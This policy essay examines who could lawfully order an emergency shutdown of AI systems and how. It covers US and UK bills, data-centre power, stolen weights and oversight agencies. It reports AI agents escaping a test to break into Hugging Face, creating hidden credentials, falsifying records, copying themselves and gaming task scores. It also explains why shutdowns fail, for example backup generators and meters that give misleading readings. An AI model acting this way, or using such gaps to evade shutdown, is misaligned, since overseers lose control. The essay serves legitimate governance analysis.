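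Better monitoring might catch such an agent, but current monitoring is unreliable. In a test that Scribner describes, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so real ones might be easier or harder to catch.

Cancelling credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program into other systems, works only if somebody knows which ones the agent has. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and block the credentials involved. MuleSoft says the order stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it. In the scenario, the agent has created extra credentials for itself, and nobody has a complete list.

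The developer cannot shut down the firm's copy of the model because it has no access to it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve this. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to shut down the copy, but the developer could not comply, and the firm itself would probably earn too little from the model to be covered by the bill.

That leaves the operator of the data centre, who could switch off the machines the firm rents and keep the rest of the building running. This is probably the best measure in the scenario, as long as the operator cooperates. Otherwise the government would have to go to court or try to cut every network connection to the building. Those connections may belong to many private companies, and the agent could stay online through any that officials missed.

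### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid laws do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency. Lawmakers did not expect that a program running by itself in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away.

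If the companies refuse to act, the government's realistic legal option is to go to court. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but the government's lawyers would first have to identify the building, name the right company and find a law that supports the request. The agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

This finding concerns what officials could do lawfully. Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. They are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where a utility would have good reason to ask which law required it to disconnect a paying customer.

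The federal government already issues emergency orders about data centres and electricity, but it does so to prevent blackouts. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in the summer that the Energy Department had issued six since May for PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia. Such orders let a grid operator make data centres switch to their own generators when demand is high. Another order in October covered "large-load customers", according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). These orders free up electricity for other users but leave the computers running, so they wouldn't help an official who wants to shut the computers down.

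The same backup power is the main physical obstacle to a shutdown, and it comes on automatically. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that when the grid supply falters, batteries instantly take over and power the computers until a generator starts. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and grid records describe several cases of this kind.

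On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line caused six brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. Many had equipment that counts such dips and typically switches to backup after three in a minute. Someone then has to reconnect the data centre to the grid by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return to the grid for hours.

A larger case followed on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in northern Virginia. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's grid, switched to backup power without warning. PJM called it the largest such event in its history. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

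Backup power can last much longer than that. Data centres ran on it for "several days" after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025, The BayNet reported, citing the state's environmental regulator. They used diesel generators, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*.

The companies in these cases had bought equipment to keep their computers on, and nobody was resisting a shutdown. To shut down such a building, someone would have to turn off the batteries and generators inside it. The obvious person to do that is the operator, but officials would have gone to the utility because the operator had already refused.

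Disconnecting data centres from the grid could also appear to have stopped the machines when it had not. On 22 July 2026, demand on PJM's grid dropped by almost 3,800 megawatts in just over a minute while the data centres kept running on their own power. An official watching only the grid's meters might have concluded that the machines had stopped.

Cutting off many data centres at once would put the grid at some risk. When demand drops suddenly, voltage and frequency rise, and large enough swings can damage equipment. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes that morning by turning down power plants. NERC warns that reconnecting large users in an uncontrolled way can also cause problems, so a utility carrying out a wide order would want to disconnect and reconnect data centres in stages.

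Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas with its own gas-fired power. Microsoft and the oil company Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away. To cut the power there, officials would have to deal with whoever ran the generators or supplied the gas.

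### Matching the order to the incident

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), say that whoever issues an order must know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. The table applies these questions to the June order and to the rogue agent in the Brown scenario.

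| Question | June 2026 order | Rogue agent in rented space |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the incident originate? | Anthropic's hosted models | One firm's machines in a shared data centre, once investigators have traced them |
| What is the least disruptive measure that would work? | A better classifier, which Anthropic did not have that day | Switching off the machines that the firm rents |
| Who owns the measure? | Anthropic | The data centre operator |
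| How can anyone verify the result? | Users find that the models no longer answer | Outside checks, because the firm's own records are false |

Almost every measure can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the links between many of them, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. According to CSET's analysis, stopping a malicious customer of a commercial model may require only blocking an address or account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, which would mean coordinating more switch operators.

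A narrow shutdown order requires officials to know more, and finding out takes time. Suppose they know that an agent is in one of ten data centres but need two hours to find out which. If the harm doubles every half hour, it will be 16 times as large by then. They could instead shut down all ten immediately and restart nine after two hours. That would be better only if the growth in harm outweighed the needless disruption at nine data centres and the agent could not leave before the shutdown took effect.

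Better identification of agents would shorten those two hours. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. In support of the bill, Representative Josh Gottheimer said of AI agents that "nobody can see them or verify who built them" (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). A standard would help most with agents whose owners followed it, but an agent that had escaped its owner might not carry accurate identification.

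### Copies outside the order's reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, shutting the model down would require everyone who runs a copy to turn it off. The government could order the developer to remove the download page and order large cloud companies to stop running the model for their customers, but it could not order people it did not know about to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes "very challenging" once they are public or in malicious hands.

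Stolen weights are in one respect a harder case than published ones, because a business that openly uses a published model may obey an order, while a thief already has a reason to hide. The developer might know that the weights had been stolen but not where they were running, and shutting down its own service would stop only the legitimate copies. A foreign government that stole the weights could run the model in a building that no outside police could enter.

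Preventing uncontrolled copies looks more promising than tracking them down later, although the tools are immature. *Technical Requirements* graded safeguards by how ready they were in 2025. It found no technological hurdle to restricting the release of dangerous open-weight models, but protecting weights from theft still needed significant work. There were not yet even working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful.

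Another idea is to build the control into the chips. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation might stop even a stolen copy, provided the thief was using such chips. The think tank says existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to coordinate so that every advanced AI chip had the mechanism.

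An American order could shut down only some foreign data centres. In June, an American order led American companies to cut off customers abroad, but the same order would have no direct force over a foreign data centre owned by a local company. Officials there would have to issue their own order under their own law, and they might not believe the warning.

A government that imports its AI can order local companies to stop using a foreign model or try to block access to it, but the model will keep running abroad. Many governments face this limit, including Britain's, which has said it "cannot simply turn AI off". Even a government willing to shut down the chips needs to know where they are, so some treaty proposals include tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

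If copies of a rogue AI had already spread around the world, only drastic options would remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. The first two would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, so they make sense only against a danger worse than the collapse of those services.

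### What would stop along with the model

Much smaller orders would also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to running the American electricity grid, transport and communications. They write that when a bank's AI fails, a customer may get an unneeded fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, people may lose power and water. They are describing failures, but a shutdown order would have the same effect on a utility that had no other way to run its equipment.

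The usual fallback is for people to take over, but this may become harder. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for humans to step in or reverse course. A water company that no longer employs night operators could not hire and train them in time after an order arrives. AI also depends on power, water and communications, so a shutdown that disrupted a utility could bring down other AI systems that nobody meant to stop.

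The June order was a mild test, because customers had been using the models for only three days. Even so, Legion LegalTech told a court that the shutdown threatened its existence. An order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would presumably cause far more disruption.

McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. A useful plan would list the tasks that depend on a model and name a substitute for each, depending on what an order might cover. An earlier version of the same model might be enough if the order covered only the newest version, as one did in June. If the order covered everything one developer ran, the organisation would need a model from another company. A halt to all frontier models would leave only people and simpler software as substitutes.

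Substitutes can also fail. If thousands of companies switched to the same rival on the same evening, the rival might not have enough computing power for them all. A hospital that planned to go back to paper would need staff who had practised doing so.

Good fallbacks would also let an authority act on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner, because the threshold for ordering a shutdown, C / (C + L), falls when a stop causes less disruption. Suppose an emergency would do 110 units of harm and the disruption from a shutdown does 10, whether or not the shutdown is needed. The harm from a needless stop (C) is then 10, the net loss that a needed one prevents (L) is 100, and the threshold is about 9%. If fallbacks halve the disruption to 5, L rises to 105 and the threshold falls to about 4.5%.

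Pendleton and colleagues argue for building such resilience now, before companies embed AI so deeply that changes become prohibitively expensive. That work would also help in an ordinary outage, so a government could find it worthwhile even if it doesn't expect a rogue AI.

### The switch as a target

Some critics think a mandatory kill switch would create more danger than it removed. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a mandatory switch would not solve that problem and would bring new risks to critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

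One such risk is that somebody else could use the switch. A hostile state might turn off the models that another country's hospitals and utilities rely on, or a criminal might threaten to do so for a ransom. The more services depend on a model, the more valuable its switch would be to an attacker. An attacker could also use the switch to disable defences, since companies such as Hugging Face use language models to spot intruders.

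How much a mandate would add to this risk depends on who operates the switch. The developer of a hosted model can already turn it off, so attackers already have a target. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the company in control of the switch, and someone who forged an order would still have to fool its staff. A switch that officials could use directly would be more dangerous, because one stolen password might be enough to trigger it. Chips that need authorisation to run would carry a similar risk, since anyone who blocked the authorisations could stop a great many of them. A mistake could stop them too, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers in 2024.

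Graduated measures would limit the damage from a misused switch. If one official's order could only slow a model or suspend a few accounts, stealing that official's credentials would achieve little. The government could require a second approval for a full shutdown, but that would also delay a genuine order.

Orders would be harder to forge if they came through an authenticated channel, which lets the recipient confirm who sent them. A government could sign its orders digitally, and the company could call back on a number it already held. Both sides would need to practise, because staff might otherwise hesitate over a genuine order, as air defence officers did on 11 September 2001. Authentication would not stop an official deceived by false monitoring data from sending a genuine order.

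Keeping earlier versions of a model ready as a backup would reduce what an attacker could gain by switching off the newest one. Customers would temporarily get a less capable service instead of none. The backup would need separate credentials and preferably separate machines, or an attacker who took control of the first switch could turn off both. The backup would also be no use if it had the same dangerous flaw, so the developer would have to test for that before moving customers such as hospitals onto it.

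## Should a president or minister hold the power?

A president or minister is a sensible choice to order an emergency shutdown, provided that the order expires soon and someone else can overturn it. They can act alone, they direct the agencies that would have to help, and they answer to voters or to someone who does. They may also have political reasons to shut a company down or to leave it alone. The American and British proposals of 2026 only partly guard against this, and their triggers would not cover some of that year's incidents.

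### What one executive can do

Speed alone is a weak argument for giving the power to a single executive. One person doesn't have to wait for colleagues, but in the model of five officials, requiring any two to agree was both faster and more accurate than relying on one.

A better argument is that a head of government can put several agencies to work at once. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the FBI before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A president could have told the FBI to send the intruders' traces to every large AI developer that day and ask whether they matched the activity of its own agents. A regulator might have needed permission to see evidence from a criminal investigation.

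If the law named one office, people would also know whom to call in an emergency. In June, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the government almost by accident and went to the Treasury Secretary, whose department did not issue the eventual order. Naming one office would help companies that receive an order too, because their staff could learn in advance who sends it and what a genuine one looks like.

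Political responsibility matters because whoever orders a shutdown must decide how much disruption a country should accept to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Technical experts can estimate how likely an emergency is and how many hospitals would lose a service, but they have no special authority to make that decision. Voters can remove a president who gets it wrong.

An American cabinet secretary has a weaker link to voters, because the president appoints and can dismiss secretaries. A law that gives the power to a secretary may not keep the president out of the decision. The Commerce Secretary signed the June letter, but reportedly at President Trump's direction. A British minister normally sits in Parliament and has to answer questions there. In British law, "the Secretary of State" means any minister with that title, so another Secretary of State could sign an order if the usual one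 couldn't be reached.

### Who gives the order under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The provisions discussed here come from a House draft dated 13 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face ended that day, but the public did not learn of it until eight days later, so the drafters could not have had that incident in mind.

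The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence agency. The Secretary would have to consult two officials, from Commerce and intelligence, but would not need their agreement, so a short conference call might be enough. The draft names no substitute if the Secretary or either official cannot be reached, though the department's ordinary rules on delegation might supply one for the Secretary.

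The order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could mean suspending a single account. The company would have to preserve the model weights and its records of what the system did, which would help investigators and make it possible to restart the model later.

The power would apply to a company only if its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing, and the company met the $500 million revenue test. That test includes affiliates' revenue and covers only the previous calendar year, so a new company whose first model became popular in March would be exempt until at least the following January.

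The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the Act's passage and every year after that. These updates could close such gaps when the industry changes. They would also let the person who holds the power decide, within limits, which companies it covers.

### A trigger that is both too narrow and too broad

The Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

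- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

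The requirement is less strict than it first appears, because only one of the four requires anyone to have been harmed. If an agent copied its own weights without permission, the Secretary could order a shutdown before the agent did anything else.

But the Secretary could not act on a forecast. Suppose testing showed that a model already in public use could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and intelligence agencies believed that a terrorist group had noticed. No covered incident would have occurred, so the Secretary would have to wait for an attack or use another law. The June order would probably not have met the requirement for a covered incident either. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5, but nobody has shown that the model had hidden anything, pursued its own goal or caused deaths or damage on that scale.

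Another part of the draft contains a more useful standard. In deciding what technical controls companies must maintain, the Secretary has to consider graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, such as moving dependent services to an earlier version of the model. The emergency power has no such standard. If Congress added it, the Secretary could impose a mild measure on evidence of a credible risk and keep a full shutdown for incidents that had begun.

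The definition of loss of control has the opposite fault of being too broad. It lists critical infrastructure, changed safety rules and stolen weights only as examples, so taken literally it could also cover a programming agent that cheats on a task because it has learned to seek a high score. Such behaviour is common enough that a determined Secretary might find a covered incident at almost any large developer. Adding RAND's requirement that the consequences be potentially catastrophic would exclude most of the trivial cases.

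### Would the July intrusion have counted?

The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Some exclusion makes sense, because companies might test less if a laboratory could face an emergency order for getting a model to resist shutdown in a test.

OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their cyber abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the episode was exempt. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the draft bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But that definition applies only to red-teaming, and the draft does not define "other structured testing". The government's reading fits the purpose of the bill better. Still, an official should not have to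 settle such a dispute while agents are taking control of another company's servers.

The same doubt would arise in most recorded incidents, because nearly all of them began in training or testing. Congress could remove that doubt by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

Most of the July agents also ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company because of its commercial products, and the draft's definition of covered technology does not require a model to be on sale, so on that reading the Secretary could have stopped the internal model. On a narrower reading, the law would apply only to the technology that the company sells. Neither reading would cover a company that kept all its models for its own use, however capable they were.

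Even if the Act had applied, the government might have learned of the intrusion too late. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, by which time the agents already controlled several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

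### Review and penalties

A company could appeal to the Secretary and to the federal appeals court in Washington. The draft doesn't set a deadline for the court's ruling or specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case. An order would have no expiry date, so it would remain in force until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. Violations of the Act's other requirements, such as failing to maintain a kill switch, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down, at least in direct revenue. The Secretary would also have to offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so the penalty could deter disobedience but could not stop it right away. The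 Attorney General would have to ask a court to order compliance to do that.

Another clause could weaken enforcement further. A violation would not count if a technical defect caused it and the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That allowance is reasonable for late paperwork, but the clause also applies it to a kill switch that fails during an emergency, where it makes little sense.

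Congress is also considering Senate bill S. 5417 and a proposal from Representative Tom Kean. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to the Bureau of AI.

### Powers the president already has

A president facing an AI emergency today would have to adapt a law written for another purpose, as the administration did in June with export controls. Three other laws might help, but each has serious limits.

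The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It might support an order against a foreign developer or foreign customers, but it would be a weak basis for one against an American company that lost control of its own model in the United States. President Trump used the same law to impose the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February.

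The Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a shutdown power. Section 706 allows the government to close facilities for wire communication if the president proclaims that a war or threat of war exists. Lawyers could argue that this covers the network links to a data centre. But an accident at an AI company would not normally amount to a threat of war, and proclaiming one might alarm other governments during a crisis.

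The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress wrote it to make factories produce things. A government could try to reserve all of a data centre's computing power and leave it idle, but a court might treat that as a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

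These powers weaken the argument that Congress can avoid abuse by refusing to pass a shutdown law. A president may act anyway, with less clarity about what is allowed. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve that problem by itself, because it would leave the older powers in place. A president who could not show that a covered incident had occurred might send another export-control letter instead. To stop presidents from bypassing the Act's safeguards, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model in an emergency.

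### The British amendment

In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power tried to add it to a cybersecurity bill that the government had introduced in November 2025. The bill already included some emergency powers for ministers. Part 4 would let the Secretary of State issue directions for national security, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

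Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, NC12, for a more specific "last-resort" power over data centres and AI systems (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Eleven other MPs supported it, including Labour members, two Conservatives, a Welsh nationalist and an independent. The amendment would have allowed ministers to create the power later through regulations.

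The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the worst harm occurred, and against human misuse as well as a runaway system. But an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would not meet the test unless it had also compromised a network.

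The amendment covered how an order would be carried out in more detail than the American bill. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, provide secure channels for the minister's instructions and hold regular drills. If the government suspected that an operator was breaking these rules, the minister or a designated person could have powers to close the premises or turn off the systems directly, which would help if the operator refused to cooperate. Before reopening, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

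Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The High Court could cancel or change the government's requirements and award compensation, but the amendment expressly gives the right to seek these remedies only when officials use their enforcement powers against a suspected offender. An operator who obeys the original order would have to rely on the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions.

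MPs debated NC12 along with many other amendments on 16 June, four days after the American order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill passed the Commons the same day and reached the Lords on 17 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

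Three peers, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extended the duties to companies that provide AI on a large scale and added prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the rules. Its trigger covered any AI system operating from a data centre, whereas Sobel's applied only to systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would leave out a model that a developer used privately. After the peers renumbered the clauses, the right to apply to the High Court referred to the wrong one.

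| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | Secretary of State | Secretary of State |
| What must be true | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe a compromised network poses a catastrophic risk | The same |
| Is human misuse covered? | Generally only after many deaths or heavy losses | Yes | Yes |
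| Are models used only inside a company covered? | Unclear | No | Yes, if they run in a data centre |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no fixed deadline | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Greatest penalty | $20 million a day | An offence, with no sentence specified | Two years in prison |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

### Why the British government refused

Peers called the power a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). For a few days in September, the government seemed open to something similar. Howse reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

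A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the proposed last-resort power, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The headline of Hale's article on the refusal quoted a blunter view, that Britain was "still going to be steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in America.

That objection is right about systems running abroad, which a British minister could not switch off, but it is less convincing about machines in Britain. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market, and his amendment would have given ministers a way to stop a dangerous system running there. The power would be useful in fewer emergencies than its supporters might hope, but that is true of most emergency powers. A stronger objection is that a British order could disrupt hospitals and banks at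 home while copies of the system kept running elsewhere.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, but he did not propose a power to order a shutdown. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also said the government was considering how companies could identify and report near misses. He described trials in which government teams had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws across 18 departments.

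These measures could shorten detection and attribution, which took up most of the time in the July incident. They would help little if officials identified a dangerous system in a British data centre and its operator refused to stop it. Preparation and a legal power would work better together, and the government has not explained why it could not have both.

On 19 October the government went further and proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is much less favourable about what appears to be the same clause, saying it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, to require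 them to test their models, and to sanction those that refuse.

Smith worries that such rules could delay Britain's access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. A shutdown power could also cause delays, because a developer that feared a sudden order might release its models elsewhere first, although it would face a similar risk in the United States.

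On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposal does not give any British official the power to enforce that principle.

### How an executive could abuse the power

The most obvious abuse would be to punish a company for political reasons. A president could shut down a model because its developer had criticised the government or refused a military contract, then cite a security threat that nobody outside government could check. Some observers suspected this motive in June because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

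A threat might work as well as an order. In June, officials demanded a withdrawal before they sent the letter. If a company gives in at that stage, there is no order for a legislature to examine or a court to overturn. Officials could use the same threat to make a company give them early access to a model or change its answers on political subjects.

Protecting a favoured company could be more dangerous. A minister might ignore a real emergency because the developer was an ally, a large employer or an important military supplier. The American bill lets a company challenge an order, but nobody can challenge a refusal to give one. Congress could require the Secretary to report any refusal to order a shutdown that the cyber agency's director had recommended. The Secretary could still refuse, but would have to answer for a decision that was on record.

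Public fear could also distort the decision. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half thought development should pause. A politician might therefore find a needless shutdown popular, particularly if it mainly disrupted foreign customers.

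Klaassen and Frazier wrote in an October article that it is "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The American and British texts are fairly clear about who would give the order. They are less precise about what it would shut off, which could be anything from a single account to a whole data centre. The weakest part is the American bill's standard for when to act. If its definition of loss of control covers ordinary misbehaviour, a Secretary could find a legal reason to shut down almost any developer's model.

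### Reasons, courts and legislatures

Requiring an official to name the model, the evidence and the milder measures considered in writing would make a pretext harder to sustain, because critics could test the stated reasons. The British amendment and the American bill would both require a report to the legislature, but the American bill also exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws. The exemption would keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential, but it could also prevent the public from judging the evidence, so an independent reviewer with a security clearance should see the full record.

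Writing a short explanation need not delay an emergency order much. The minister could send one page with the order and follow with a fuller account within days. Also requiring officials to record informal shutdown requests would discourage them from relying on threats.

Courts can overturn an order, but they are often reluctant to overrule a government on national security, and a case may lapse before they rule, as the lawsuit over the June order did. A law could prevent that by letting judges rule on an emergency order after it had ended. The power to award compensation in the British amendment would also help, since a company would still have something to gain from the case after the order ended. But ministers might hesitate in a real emergency if compensation came out of their own department's budget, so a central fund would be a better source.

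Legislatures can question a minister in public, but stopping one is harder. Sobel's amendment promised a debate without a binding vote, and a British government usually has a majority in the Commons. In the United States, a president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency. Trump did so in 2019, after Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override him. With an expiry clause, the president would have to win support to continue the shutdown, instead of opponents needing a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it.

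## Should an independent agency or the AI companies hold it?

An AI company can stop its own hosted model faster than any agency could order it to, but it would bear much of the loss from stopping and only part of the harm from continuing. An independent agency has less reason to wait, but under the most detailed American proposal of 2026 it would probably take days to decide. California's plan combines the two, with the state stepping in if a company refuses to act.

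### A federal review agency

In July 2026 Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, proposed that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, together with a narrow emergency power. He argues that if the agency could assess a model but not act on its findings, the government would have to rely on unsuitable laws, as it did in June. He also argues that a power to act without a credible assessor would lead to orders based on claims that nobody had checked.

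The agency would normally spend 30 days reviewing a frontier model before its release. If it faced a credible and acute threat, it could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Outside experts would check the evidence, and the agency would have to explain its finding in writing within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

The order could be much milder than a shutdown. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency might require only a fix and closer monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could limit access and require better records. It would temporarily restrict a model if people could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

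This procedure might have avoided the June shutdown. A review that began on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak, would have ended on Sunday. It would mainly have had to find out whether the jailbreak let the models do anything that other public models could not. Anthropic's later tests suggest it did not, in which case the agency would have asked for a fix and left the models running. But if officials had been right about the danger, the models would have stayed available two days longer than they did.

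Rasser expects critics to say that the industry or the president would capture such an agency. He answers that the process was already captured in June, when a company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown with no independent check. To protect the agency, he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and have it expire unless Congress periodically renews it.

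Fixed terms help only if the president cannot dismiss an agency's leaders early, and the Supreme Court has made that harder to guarantee. In 2020 it ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the federal consumer finance agency at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this.

### Which incidents would 72 hours suit?

Rasser argues that the agency could complete a credible review in three days, even though developers test their own models for months, because it would only be checking one specific claim against results it already held from the review before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release.

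That answer is convincing for a jailbreak of a public model, but less so for the July intrusion into Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agency would probably have had no earlier results for that model. It would also have had to find out first whose agents they were, which is a different job from testing a claim about a known model.

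A 72-hour review is too long for many emergencies. If one had started when the July agents first took confidential data, it would have ended more than 14 hours after their last recorded action at Hugging Face. If harm doubled every 12 hours, it would grow 64-fold during the review. The agency could only investigate something as fast as the Slammer worm afterwards.

The procedure would suit a dangerous flaw that nobody had yet exploited, or misbehaviour that had gone on for weeks before anyone noticed. The agency might also finish early, since nothing in the proposal suggests it must take all three days.

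Congress could make the procedure faster by letting the agency impose a mild restriction at the start of the review. The agency might slow a model or suspend the suspicious accounts within an hour, then use the 72 hours to decide whether to lift the restriction or widen it. A false alarm would give users up to three days of reduced service, whereas in June they lost the models completely for 18 days.

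### Staff, money and a telephone line

CAISI could not do this work today. In July, Rasser said it had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. He puts its funding at about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, and other proposals would provide $100 million.

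Thirty people are too few for an emergency service that also has to test models. Keeping two of them on duty at all times would take 336 working hours a week. That is more than eight full-time employees, or over a quarter of the staff, before allowing for holidays. The centre also lacks independence, because the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss its leaders at will.

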